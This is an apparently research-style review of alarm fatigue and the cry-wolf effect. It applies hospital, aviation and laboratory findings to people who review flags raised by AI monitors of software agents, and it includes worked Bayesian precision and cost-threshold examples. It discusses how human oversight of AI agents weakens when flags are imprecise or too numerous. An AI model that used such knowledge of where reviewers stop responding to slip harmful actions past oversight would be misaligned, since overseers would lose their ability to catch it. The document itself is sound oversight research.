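# Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect when people review AI flags

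## What alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect are, and what has to be estimated

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after they have received too many, or too many that required no action. Much of the research comes from hospitals, where intensive care nurses work among monitors and pumps that each sound their own alarms. Related work covers air traffic controllers, plant operators and people who click through security warnings on their phones. The same problem arises wherever an AI system sorts through cases, such as the actions of a software agent, and sends the suspicious ones to a person. A *flag* is the AI system's signal that a case needs a person's attention. Flags protect people only if the person who receives them responds, so we need to estimate how likely a response is when most flags are wrong, when there are a great many of them, or when the whole team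 has got used to dismissing them.

Alarm fatigue has no agreed definition. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes busy workers who become desensitized to safety alerts and so ignore them or respond badly. The primer attributes this to the number of alerts and, further, to most of them being clinically inconsequential, so that clinicians rightly ignore most alerts but end up ignoring the critical ones too. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications for a common definition and found that many defined the term loosely or not at all. In the definition they propose, a cause (repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms) leads to an inner state (sensory overload, emotional strain) and then to a behaviour (reduced responsiveness). A nurse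 who ignores nine alarms in ten but feels no strain fits only about half of this definition. The behaviour is what matters for judging whether a flag will prevent harm, and questionnaires, the most common measure in the publications they reviewed, are at best indirect evidence of it.

The cry-wolf effect is narrower than alarm fatigue. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes people who meet repeated false alarms, come to mistrust the alarm system, and then respond more slowly or stop responding. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) lists two symptoms: true alerts that get no response, and a delay in the response to every alert. The delay matters because a controller's correct response can come too late to prevent harm. Michels and colleagues treat the cry-wolf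 effect as one cause of alarm fatigue and add that too many true alarms can also cause it.

### Distrust, overload and habituation

A reviewer can dismiss a flag after two seconds for different reasons that look the same in a log. They may have learned to distrust a source that is usually wrong, have more flags than they have time to sort, or have stopped noticing a signal that always looks the same.

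People learn from experience to distrust alarms, and they are often right to. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems tend to set alarm thresholds very low so that they miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators learn this. Manzey and colleagues treat the operator's response as a decision under uncertainty. Someone who knew the precision of the alarms (the share that are correct, also called positive predictive value) and how harmful each kind of mistake was would answer every alarm if the precision was above a certain threshold and none if it was below. Real operators who are told that 80% of alarms are correct often act on about 80% of them instead, which psychologists call probability matching. Operators can respond in either of these ways without being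 tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a qualitative study, one participant said that the hospital's record system currently gave no effective alerts: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

People can be overloaded even when every flag is correct, if they receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. The nurses in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) described a mismatch between the demands of alarms and the resources they had to meet them, which varied with staffing, the state of the patients and their own condition. So a count of flags means little unless it is compared with the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with other duties may be unable to keep up with a hundred flags a day that another could handle easily.

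*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the best attempt to tell overload apart from a fading response. It used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any reminder dropped by 30%, while the number of patients or visits in a year made no detectable difference. This suggests that the number of reminders at the moment of decision matters more than the total amount of work, though a yearly count of visits is a crude measure of how busy a clinician was on a given afternoon. Ancker and colleagues also count uninformative alerts as overload. They could not check a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats for the same patient within a year as a stand-in. Acceptance fell by 10% for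 every five-point rise in the share of repeats. That could be overload, but it could also be distrust, because a clinician who has learned that repeats carry no new information would behave in the same way.

Habituation means responding less to a signal because it has occurred before. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues say that the brain builds a model of a warning at first sight, automatically compares later warnings with it, and pays less attention when they match. In their field experiment, students installed apps on their own phones for three working weeks and were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time. Average adherence fell from 87% to 64%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so overload probably doesn't explain the drop. Distrust of the warnings is harder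 to rule out, because only about a third of them listed a risky permission and the apps were in fact safe. However, some students got warnings that kept changing in appearance, with permissions chosen in the same random way, and their adherence fell more slowly. This supports habituation in particular, because a difference in trust would not explain the gap.

The clinical evidence for habituation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was a flu-vaccination reminder, and they attribute the drop to the season. The other five may have stayed flat because the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and new content in the same pop-up box may not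 be a new signal. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists transfer between signals that share features as a property of habituation.

Animal experiments offer a cleaner test. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* reports an experiment in which rats worked to switch on a light at the front of a chamber and gradually responded less. When the light was moved to the rear, they responded more than they had at the start. Muscle fatigue would not explain this recovery, because moving the light does not rest the muscles. A manager of a review queue can run a similar test by changing how the flag looks, without changing its content or accuracy, and checking whether responses jump.

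These causes need different remedies. Better precision reduces distrust, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has more accurate flags than time to check them. Fewer flags relieve overload, but if flags are removed at random, the rest are wrong just as often and the distrust remains. Habituation grows when signals are frequent and fades when they stop, so the remedy is to vary the signals or send them less often. Novelty also wears off with repetition, so a new colour scheme helps only for a while, and it may not help at all if the flag is almost always wrong. In practice the causes tend to occur together, and one change can address more than one of them. Removing wrong flags, for example, both raises precision and lowers volume, so an improvement doesn't show whether low precision or high volume was causing the harm.

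### The response probability

The quantity to estimate is the *response probability*, the probability that a correct flag leads to the right human action in time. How quickly people dismiss incorrect flags is not part of this definition, but it affects the response probability indirectly, through their workload and habits.

A correct flag can fail at several points, and it helps to write the probability as a product of steps:

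response probability = P(noticed) × P(opened | noticed) × P(judged correctly | opened) × P(acted on in time | judged correctly)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the correct flags that passed the previous step. For example, one factor is the share of noticed flags that reviewers opened, and the next is the share of opened flags that they judged correctly. With these definitions, the product is exact even if the steps are not independent. The result is wrong when the factors come from different sources. If the share of flags opened comes from a quiet week and the accuracy of judgement from a busy one, the product doesn't give the correct rate for either week.

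The response probability can be low even when reviewers do well at each of the four steps. If they succeed at each step 90% of the time, the response probability is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, so about one correct flag in three has no effect.

The three explanations should also affect the steps differently. Habituation should show up mainly in noticing. Distrust should show up in opening, where the reviewer decides whether the flag deserves a look. Manzey and colleagues point out that an operator who can check an alarm against other information can comply, ignore it, or check first, and that checking takes time that other tasks also need. Overload can affect any step, though a shortage of time will tend to worsen the judgement and delay the action. These are expectations based on the mechanisms, not measurements, but they suggest where to look when the overall figure is bad.

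Estimating the last factor requires a specific time limit for "in time". The limit may be seconds when an agent is about to delete a database, or an hour when it has drafted a misleading report that somebody will send an hour later.

*Human reliability analysis* is an engineering discipline that estimates how likely people are to fail at defined tasks within a larger system. It developed in the 1960s and, according to Simon French of Manchester Business School, at first treated the person as one more component that might break. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) was written to help analysts judge how human error affects the safety equipment of a nuclear plant. Its central quantity is the *human error probability*, the probability that a person fails at a task, which for flags is one minus the response probability.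 A more recent method, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), divides an action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, plus coordination where several teams are involved. The action generally fails if any one of these fails. Analysts adjust the error probabilities for conditions such as training, interruptions and time pressure, which the field usually calls performance-shaping factors. They estimate the probability of running out of time separately. If P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of a mental or practical slip and P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the action takes longer than the situation allows, the overall error probability is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). With 10% for slips and 5% for lateness, that comes to 14.5%. The four-step chain combines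 probabilities in the same way, but includes lateness in its last step.

### How precision follows from the base rate

Precision enters this estimate as a cause. It is a property of the flags, but it shapes what reviewers come to expect of them, and it can be shockingly low for a system that looks excellent on paper. Three quantities fix it. The *base rate*, *b*, is the share of all cases that are truly bad. The *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of bad cases that the system flags, and the *false positive rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, then gives

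precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both bad and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all cases that are flagged for any reason.

Take a hypothetical monitor, System A, that watches 100,000 actions by AI agents each day. Ten of these actions are harmful. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so a day's work looks like this:

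| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |
| All actions | about 1,009 | about 98,991 | 100,000 |

Nine of about 1,009 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. The developer can truthfully say that the system catches nine in ten harmful actions and leaves 99% of harmless ones unflagged, but the reviewer sees about 111 wrong flags for each correct one. Manzey and colleagues note that operators can estimate the precision from experience but not the technical rates behind it. If the flags arrive in random order, a reviewer has a 41% chance of seeing no correct flags in a hundred.

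Precision is this low mainly because the base rate is low. Even with perfect sensitivity, it would rise only to about 1%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, the same monitor would produce 900 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, a precision of about 48%. On a test set in which half the cases are harmful, which a developer might well use, its precision would be about 99%. A precision figure therefore can't be interpreted without the base rate that produced it. For half the flags to be correct at System A's real base rate, with the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to drop from one in 100 to about one in 11,000.

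Flags can be worth checking even when precision is low. At System A's precision, checking every flag is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a harmful action, minus the effort of the check, is more than about 111 times the effort of checking a wrong flag. It easily could be if the harmful actions are bad enough. So the best policy for the organization may be to open every flag, even though the reviewer's daily experience suggests that flags aren't worth opening. A reviewer who used probability matching would act on flags about as often as they are correct. If that reviewer couldn't tell correct flags from wrong ones, they would catch a correct flag only once every twelve days or so, although nine arrive each day.

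About 99.999% of the actions in System A's unflagged column are harmless, because harmful actions are rare to begin with. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when a warning sounds, from *reliance*, staying at ease when none does. A reviewer of System A has good statistical grounds for reliance but very poor ones for unquestioning compliance. However carefully the reviewer checks the flagged actions, though, relying on System A means missing the one harmful action in ten that it doesn't flag. The sensitivity times the response probability gives the share of harmful actions that the system and reviewer stop together. With the 66% response probability from the illustration above, that share is about 59%.

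### When a true alarm needs no action

The terms "correct" and "wrong" used so far are too simple, because an alarm can be correct and still require no action. A heart monitor's alarm is *invalid* if the event it signals did not happen, for example when the patient moved and disturbed the sensor. If the patient's oxygen level really dips but returns to normal within seconds, the alarm is *valid*, but the nurse has nothing to do. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) defines a *nonactionable* alarm as one that does not require clinical intervention, which covers both cases. Counting valid alarms can therefore give a very different impression from counting nonactionable ones. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count in which 70.8% of alarms were valid, while other hospital studies put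 the nonactionable share above 80%.

The two kinds may also do different harm. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* links false positive alarms to apathy and mistrust, and clinically insignificant ones to distraction and to staff disabling the alarm system. The line between them cannot be sharp, since a nurse who has answered a string of brief, self-correcting dips is unlikely to care that the sensor was accurate. Ancker and colleagues go further and call an uninformative alert essentially a false alarm, which seems right from the point of view of the person who has to respond.

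AI flags have the same ambiguity. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent has read a file of passwords. If the agent did not read the file, the flag is invalid. If the agent read it because the user asked it to, or if the flag repeats earlier ones about an incident that a colleague has already dealt with, the flag is valid but nonactionable. Reviewers need to intervene only on the remaining flags.

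A statement of precision therefore needs a definition of what deserves action. For System A, "harmful" has meant that someone should step in. Suppose 200 of its roughly one thousand wrong flags describe real but trivial breaches of a rule. Its precision is about 21% if a flag counts as correct whenever the agent broke a rule, but still 0.9% if it counts only when someone should step in. Both figures are correct, but the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate must all use the same definition, or the precision calculated with Bayes' rule will be wrong.

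To estimate the precision of the flags, someone has to first define what counts as a correct flag, then apply that definition to a sample of flags without knowing what the reviewers did with them. Counting a flag as correct whenever a reviewer acted on it uses data that are easy to get, but the measure is circular. Reviewers who have stopped paying attention will act on fewer flags, which will lower the measured precision and make their dismissals look justified.

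## How precision affects response: experiments on false alarms

Psychologists usually study false alarms by giving people a simulated control panel, setting the precision of its alarms, and recording how often and how quickly they respond. These experiments show roughly how the response probability changes as precision falls. The results vary a good deal, and much of the variation depends on whether people could check an alarm before acting on it.

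People who use probability matching respond to a steadily smaller share of alarms as precision falls, while people who respond in an all-or-nothing way answer nearly all alarms until precision drops below a personal cut-off, and then answer none. Researchers have also proposed a different threshold, a level of reliability below which a person does worse with the aid than without it.

### Slower responses and fewer of them

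*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) is an early book-length account of what happens after a threat fails to arrive. Its experiments began with a simple threat and added complications: the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat, the chance to take protective action, and time pressure. Breznitz also tried to restore the credibility of warnings by explaining why earlier ones had been false, an obvious approach to try with AI flags too. But these experiments studied fear of a threat to oneself. A person reviewing flags about somebody else's database has less reason to be afraid, so the later experiments with control panels are a closer match.

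In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how response time changed with precision. According to the summary by Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded at once when precision was 39% or higher, but shifted clearly to slow responses at 25%, the lowest level in the experiment. This looks more like a step somewhere between 25% and 39% than a gradual decline, at least for that task. Many real alarm systems have precision well below that step.

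The best-known evidence for probability matching comes from a doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993). In the experiment, 138 students worked on two computer tasks in turn while alarms of low, medium or high urgency interrupted them. Across three blocks, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% used an all-or-none strategy. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on responses. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), a journal article, reported the same 90/10 split.

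Matching is a poor strategy for someone who has no way to tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose a share *p* of the alarms are true and the person responds to a share *r* of them, chosen without any further information. The share of correct decisions is then

*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the share of alarms that were true and got a response, and the second is the share that were false and ignored. At a precision of 75%, responding to every alarm gives 75% correct decisions and misses no true alarms. Matching gives 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, and misses a quarter of the true alarms. At a precision of 25%, matching again gives 62.5%, while ignoring every alarm gives 75%.

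People match in many other settings, even when it loses them money. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people went on matching for real money when there was no pattern to find, so the habit can't always be defended as a way of looking for patterns. Many of them rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it, and they scored lower than others on a test of whether people question an intuitive answer. This suggests that matching is often an unexamined first impulse. If so, telling reviewers plainly what to do with a doubtful flag could reduce it.

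### What changes when people can check

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of precision and, more importantly, compared people who could check an alarm with people who couldn't. Their participants played operators at a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a green light meant the product was fine and a red light was the alarm. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, and had to do mental arithmetic to order chemicals at the same time. In every condition, the alarm system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. To get precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the researchers changed only the share of containers that were bad, from about 5% to about 82%. People can therefore respond very differently to the same detector in two workplaces with different base rates.

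In the first of the four experiments, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was correct. By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were 10% correct responded to only about 16% of them. Because they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, they must have responded to only about 16% of the true alarms too. Students whose alarms were 70% or 90% correct responded to nearly all of them.

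Average response rates at the lower precision levels looked like almost perfect probability matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some, and three answered practically all of them. Even the students with a mixed strategy tended to respond more often than matching would predict. They answered 20% of alarms at a precision of 10%, 66% at 50% and 84% at 70%. At 30% they answered 47%, and this was the only level where the gap was too small to rule out matching.

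This is hard to reconcile with Bliss's finding that 90% of participants were matchers. The definition of matching may explain part of the difference, since matching and answering nearly every alarm look the same when 90% of alarms are true. The students at the simulated plant also practiced with feedback and then saw a table of the true rates, and people who know the exact odds may be more willing to commit to one policy. Whatever the reason, a manager who sees a team respond to half its flags shouldn't assume that each reviewer responds to half. Some may respond to every flag and others to none, in which case whether a correct flag gets a response depends mostly on who receives it.

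In the second experiment, 80 students could look up the true state of a container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. With this one change, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most students checked nearly every alarm. Across the groups with a precision of 10% or 30%, only two students ignored more than half the alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored more than 90%. In the third experiment, with 60 new students, a check took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

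Students were also less willing to risk a miss than a false alarm. At 90% precision, they often acted on an alarm without checking and accepted a one-in-ten chance of reworking a good container. At 10% precision, they could have ignored every alarm with the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong, but they checked instead. The points they earned gave them no reason to treat the two errors differently. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses feel worse, or that people find it easier to forgive themselves for following a warning than for ignoring one.

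This is encouraging for AI flags, because a reviewer can usually open a log and check. But when most flags are false, overall accuracy can be high even if reviewers miss many of the true ones. When precision was 10%, meaning that one alarm in ten was true, students made the right decision on 98% of alarms. If all the wrong decisions were true alarms that the students ignored, they missed 2 out of every 10 true alarms, and their response probability was 80% rather than 98%. In the first experiment, a student who ignored every alarm at that precision would have been right 90% of the time with a response probability of zero.

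In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had a third task, exchanging coolant in a fixed sequence of steps. The cry-wolf effect returned, but only at the lowest precision. When 10% of alarms were true, the students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. So the effect of low precision depends on how busy people are, and an estimate that multiplies a precision penalty from a quiet laboratory by a workload penalty from elsewhere could easily be wrong.

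The conditions were also easier than those of most review queues. A check took seconds rather than minutes and always gave the right answer. Each block lasted about 13 minutes, and the students earned a bonus for good performance. None of the laboratory experiments described here tested a precision below 10%, about eleven times System A's 0.9%. We can only guess whether the response would fall further at 0.9% or people would keep checking as long as checks are quick.

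### Effects on compliance and reliance

In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and leave reliance alone, because they give people reason to doubt an alarm when it sounds but not to worry when it is silent. Misses should do the opposite. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested this distinction after an experiment that varied how valid a warning was and how close it appeared to the thing people had to judge. Participants adjusted only partly to the warnings' validity and kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Those were hardest to ignore when they were built into the information participants were judging. So low precision doesn't always lead to neglect, and how a flag is displayed can make people respond to it more than its precision warrants.

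In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge, and had to press a key when its reading left a safe range that kept changing. This failure occurred in half the trials. One group worked without help, and the other three each had a voice alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. In the main part of the experiment, the alarm prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so its precision was 56%.

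| Alarm | Precision | True alarms that participants agreed with | Time to report those failures | Detection score (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 96% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 93% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

A higher detection score means a person is better at separating real failures from normal readings. The response time for the group without an alarm is for comparable failures.

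Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms still agreed with 93% of true alarms, but took about four times as long as the group with the perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues think the students were double-checking the gauge before they answered. The delay did no harm here because they had at least 18 seconds, but it would have been a failure under a one-second limit. A study that counted only whether people eventually responded would have found almost no cry-wolf effect. The students also agreed with about a third of the false alarms, so any double-checking wasn't very good.

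False alarms reduced reliance as well. In the seconds before any failure or alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone system kept the target less well centred than students with a perfect alarm or no alarm. They had apparently been watching the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could safely have relied on it. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. They also suggest that the number of interruptions may have disrupted the joystick task, or that the students may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm.

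Manzey and colleagues saw no such spillover. Their participants relied on green lights when those were usually right, however many red lights were false. The difference may come from the tasks or from the mix of errors, since the alarm at the simulated plant produced both false alarms and misses. Whether false alarms reduce reliance matters for AI oversight because a reviewer who no longer trusts the absence of a flag will start looking through unflagged cases. With System A, the reviewer would be looking for one harmful action among almost 99,000, which would use up the time needed to review the flags.

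Accepting more false alarms can sometimes improve performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a flight-like tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had alerts with as many misses as false alarms. Another 12 had a lower alert threshold, which produced four false alarms for each miss and a precision of about 70%. The second group was about a second slower in some conditions, but it was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic (a detection score of 3.38 against 1.89) and better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that they can't fully explain so large a gain. They also warn against extending the result to systems with a precision well below 50%, where they expect a stronger cry-wolf effect.

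### The level at which an aid stops helping

Wickens and Colcombe also cite earlier work suggesting that a diagnostic aid must be about 75% reliable to be useful. Below that, people may keep depending on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues fits this. Both of their imperfect alarms were right on 60% of trials, and students who had one detected failures less well, on average, than students with no alarm.

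Reliability here means the share of all the system's outputs that are right, with silence counted as an output, so this finding is not a rule that at least 75% of flags must be correct. System A is right about 99% of the time by this measure because it correctly leaves nearly all harmless actions unflagged, but its precision is 0.9%. Failures were common in these experiments, so reliability and precision were never that far apart. For rare events, reliability is almost useless for predicting what a reviewer will experience.

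The threshold must also depend on how well people do without an alarm. A student watching a single gauge can do the job unaided, so a bad alarm can easily make things worse. But nobody can read 100,000 agent actions a day, so a poor monitor may still be better than none for that job, even if its flags would be useless to somebody who could inspect every action directly.

### When it makes sense to ignore a flag

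To judge whether a low response rate is a mistake, we need to know what a sensible person would do. Let *p* be the precision, *c* the cost of checking one flag, and *L* the loss that a check prevents when the flag is correct. Every check costs *c*, and a share *p* of checks save *L*, so the average gain per check is

*p* × *L* − *c*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If a check takes 5 minutes and catching a harmful action saves 1,000 minutes of repair work, the threshold is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

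System A passes this test with a precision of 0.9%. Checking all of its roughly 1,009 daily flags would take about 84 hours and save 150, a net gain of 66 hours, but it would require ten or eleven people. A single reviewer can check about 96 flags in an eight-hour day and will find a correct one on most days but not all. Each check is still worthwhile on average. The remaining flags go unchecked because there are too few staff, and it would be unfair to record that as neglect by the reviewer.

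The threshold is much higher when people must act on a flag without checking it. Suppose that stopping an agent needlessly causes a loss of *W*. Stopping it on every flag is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, so *p* must exceed *W*/(*L* + *W*). If a needless stop wastes 60 minutes and *L* is still 1,000 minutes, the threshold is about 5.7%. It would make sense to check System A's flags but not to stop the agent every time one appears. In the plant experiment without checks, both errors lost the same number of points, so the threshold was 50%. The students who ignored alarms at a precision of 10% were making the right choice under that scoring, though the same behaviour in a real plant could be disastrous. Manzey and colleagues conclude that operators should have binding orders to respond to every alarm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and no check is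 possible.

Their second experiment also shows that people can check too much. Students earned two points for a right decision, lost two for a wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each chemical order. Compared with the first experiment, students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less completed about 14 fewer orders per block, which lost them around 21 points. At a precision of 10%, a block contained about 42 alarms, and checking them rather than ignoring them all gained only about 13 points. At 30%, checking gained about 47. This calculation is rough because it uses one average for the lost orders, but it suggests that students at 30% were right to check and those at 10% checked more than the points justified.

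Reviewers can use the threshold to tell sensible neglect from harmful neglect if they apply it to each recognizable kind of flag and not only to the average. Suppose 800 of System A's flags come from one noisy rule and only one of them is correct, a precision of about 0.1%. Of the other 209, eight are correct, or about 4%. A reviewer who ignores the noisy rule's flags saves 4,000 minutes of checking and loses 1,000 by missing the correct one. This is sensible, although it limits the response probability to eight in nine, or 89%. A reviewer who is tired of flags in general and also ignores the other 209 saves another 1,045 minutes but loses another 8,000.

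The person who bears *c* is often not the one who benefits from *L*. A reviewer spends five minutes on each check, while the savings go to the organization or its customers. If the reviewer's boss counts closed flags and nobody counts harmful actions caught, the reviewer's personal threshold may be far above 0.5%. Dismissing flags would then be reasonable for the reviewer even though it harms everyone else, and telling the reviewer to be more vigilant wouldn't change that.

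All of this assumes that a flag's precision is known and that *L* is about the same for every correct flag. When harms range from a lost afternoon to a destroyed company, the average *L* can depend on events that have never happened, and two careful people may choose very different thresholds. Calculating the threshold for both a low and a high value of *L* helps. If the precision is above the threshold in both cases, they don't need to agree on *L*.

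### Missing a rare target after opening the flag

A reviewer who opens every flag can still miss harmful cases. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they inspect every item. They call this the prevalence effect. In the four-step chain, it lowers the probability that a reviewer judges a flag correctly after opening it, whereas the cry-wolf effect makes reviewers less willing to look.

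When a reviewer sees only flagged cases, the prevalence of harmful cases among them equals the precision of the flags. Low precision can therefore reduce the response probability in two ways, because reviewers may leave some flags unopened and wrongly clear some of those they open.

This can happen because people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or because they want stronger evidence before they believe they have found a target. Wanting stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer finds something in a log that is 20 times as likely to appear if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. If half of all flags are correct, Bayes' rule puts the probability of harm at about 95%. If 0.9% are correct, the same evidence raises it only to about 15%. A reviewer who reports whichever answer is more likely would clear the case, and would be right about 85% of the time.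 But a 15% chance of harm is a very good reason to look further when a miss is 200 times as bad as an extra check. The mistake is to clear the case because the action is probably harmless, without considering whether the chance of harm justifies another five minutes of checking.

Missed targets also raise the threshold for checking. If a check catches only a share *q* of the harmful cases it covers, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/(*q* × *L*). With *q* at 50%, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5% to 1%, and System A's flags are no longer worth checking, because they need a *q* above about 56%. A manager who responds to low precision by telling people to check faster may therefore make them so careless that the checks cost more than they save.

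The simulated-plant experiments could not have found this effect, because every alarm check gave a clear answer. Reading an agent's log to decide whether it deleted files for a good reason is much more like searching a suitcase than checking one of those alarms. This is another reason to treat those students' high accuracy as an upper limit.

### Air traffic controllers and tornado warnings

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from people at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. They used the tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. Of the alerts, 47% were false.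 Yet where the false alert rate was higher, controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them later, and aircraft did not lose separation more often.

This evidence comes from experienced staff with lives at stake, so it should count for more than a student's behaviour in a 13-minute game. But the precision was 53%, well above the range in which Getty and colleagues saw responses slow down, so the laboratory results give no reason to expect a large effect here. The comparison also covered only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. It doesn't show what the same controllers would do if 99 alerts in 100 were false.

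Controllers also watch the traffic continuously, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. Those actions didn't depend on trust in the alert, so even many false alerts would be unlikely to reduce them. The study therefore shows that the system of controller, radar and alert kept working. It is weaker evidence that people keep responding to an unreliable alert when they have no other information.

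A controller can also judge many alerts by glancing at a screen already in front of them, and a miss could kill everyone on two aircraft. Because *c* is so small and *L* is so large, the threshold is low enough that even a very imprecise alert deserves a look. In the plant experiments, too, easy access to the facts did more than anything else to keep people responding.

Controllers are not necessarily immune, however. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) discusses alerts in West African upper airspace, where a system with more than 11 types of alarm recorded 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, or about one a day. It warns that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms that share the same sound. The paper did not measure this effect, but a similar problem could arise with AI flags. If a very precise monitor and a very noisy one send flags to the same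 queue in the same format, the reviewer experiences their combined precision. If the precise monitor sent ten flags, nine of them correct, and the noisy one sent a thousand wrong ones, less than 1% of the flags in the queue would be correct.

Studies of tornado warnings disagree about whether people in places with more false alarms are less likely to take shelter. The question is hard to study. A tornado damages only a narrow strip of the area a warning covers, so a warning that forecasters record as correct can seem false to most of the people who received it. A near miss, however, can convince people that the warning was justified. Places with many false alarms may also have more tornadoes, different housing and more practice at sheltering, any of which could hide a cry-wolf effect or create the appearance of one.

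Families under a tornado warning are in some ways like the controllers. They can check the warning by looking at the sky, turning on the television or ringing a neighbour, and a missed tornado might kill them. They receive far fewer warnings than a reviewer who sees hundreds of flags a week, so they have less chance to learn that most are false or to get used to them.

Reviewers of AI flags often have none of these protections. They typically see an agent's actions only after a monitor flags them, so they can't anticipate trouble as a controller does. Checking may mean reading a long log, and the harm from a miss usually falls on someone else, perhaps weeks later. The closest laboratory comparison is probably the students who had three tasks and alarms with a precision of 10%, and they ignored most of those alarms.

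## How alarm volume affects response: evidence from hospitals

Participants in the laboratory experiments heard false alarms for about fifteen minutes. Hospital nurses hear them for years while caring for sick patients and doing several other jobs, so hospitals are a good place to study the effect of alarm volume. Hospital alarms are also very imprecise. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) collected studies of bedside monitors, which track signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The share of alarms that were actionable was 20% to 36% on adult wards, under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 3% to 13% in children's intensive care and 1% on the only children's ward studied. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in method, which were large enough that Paine and colleagues did not calculate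 an overall figure.

Only two of the 24 observational studies in the review tested whether nurses respond more slowly when there are more alarms. That is little evidence for an idea that hospitals and regulators have widely accepted.

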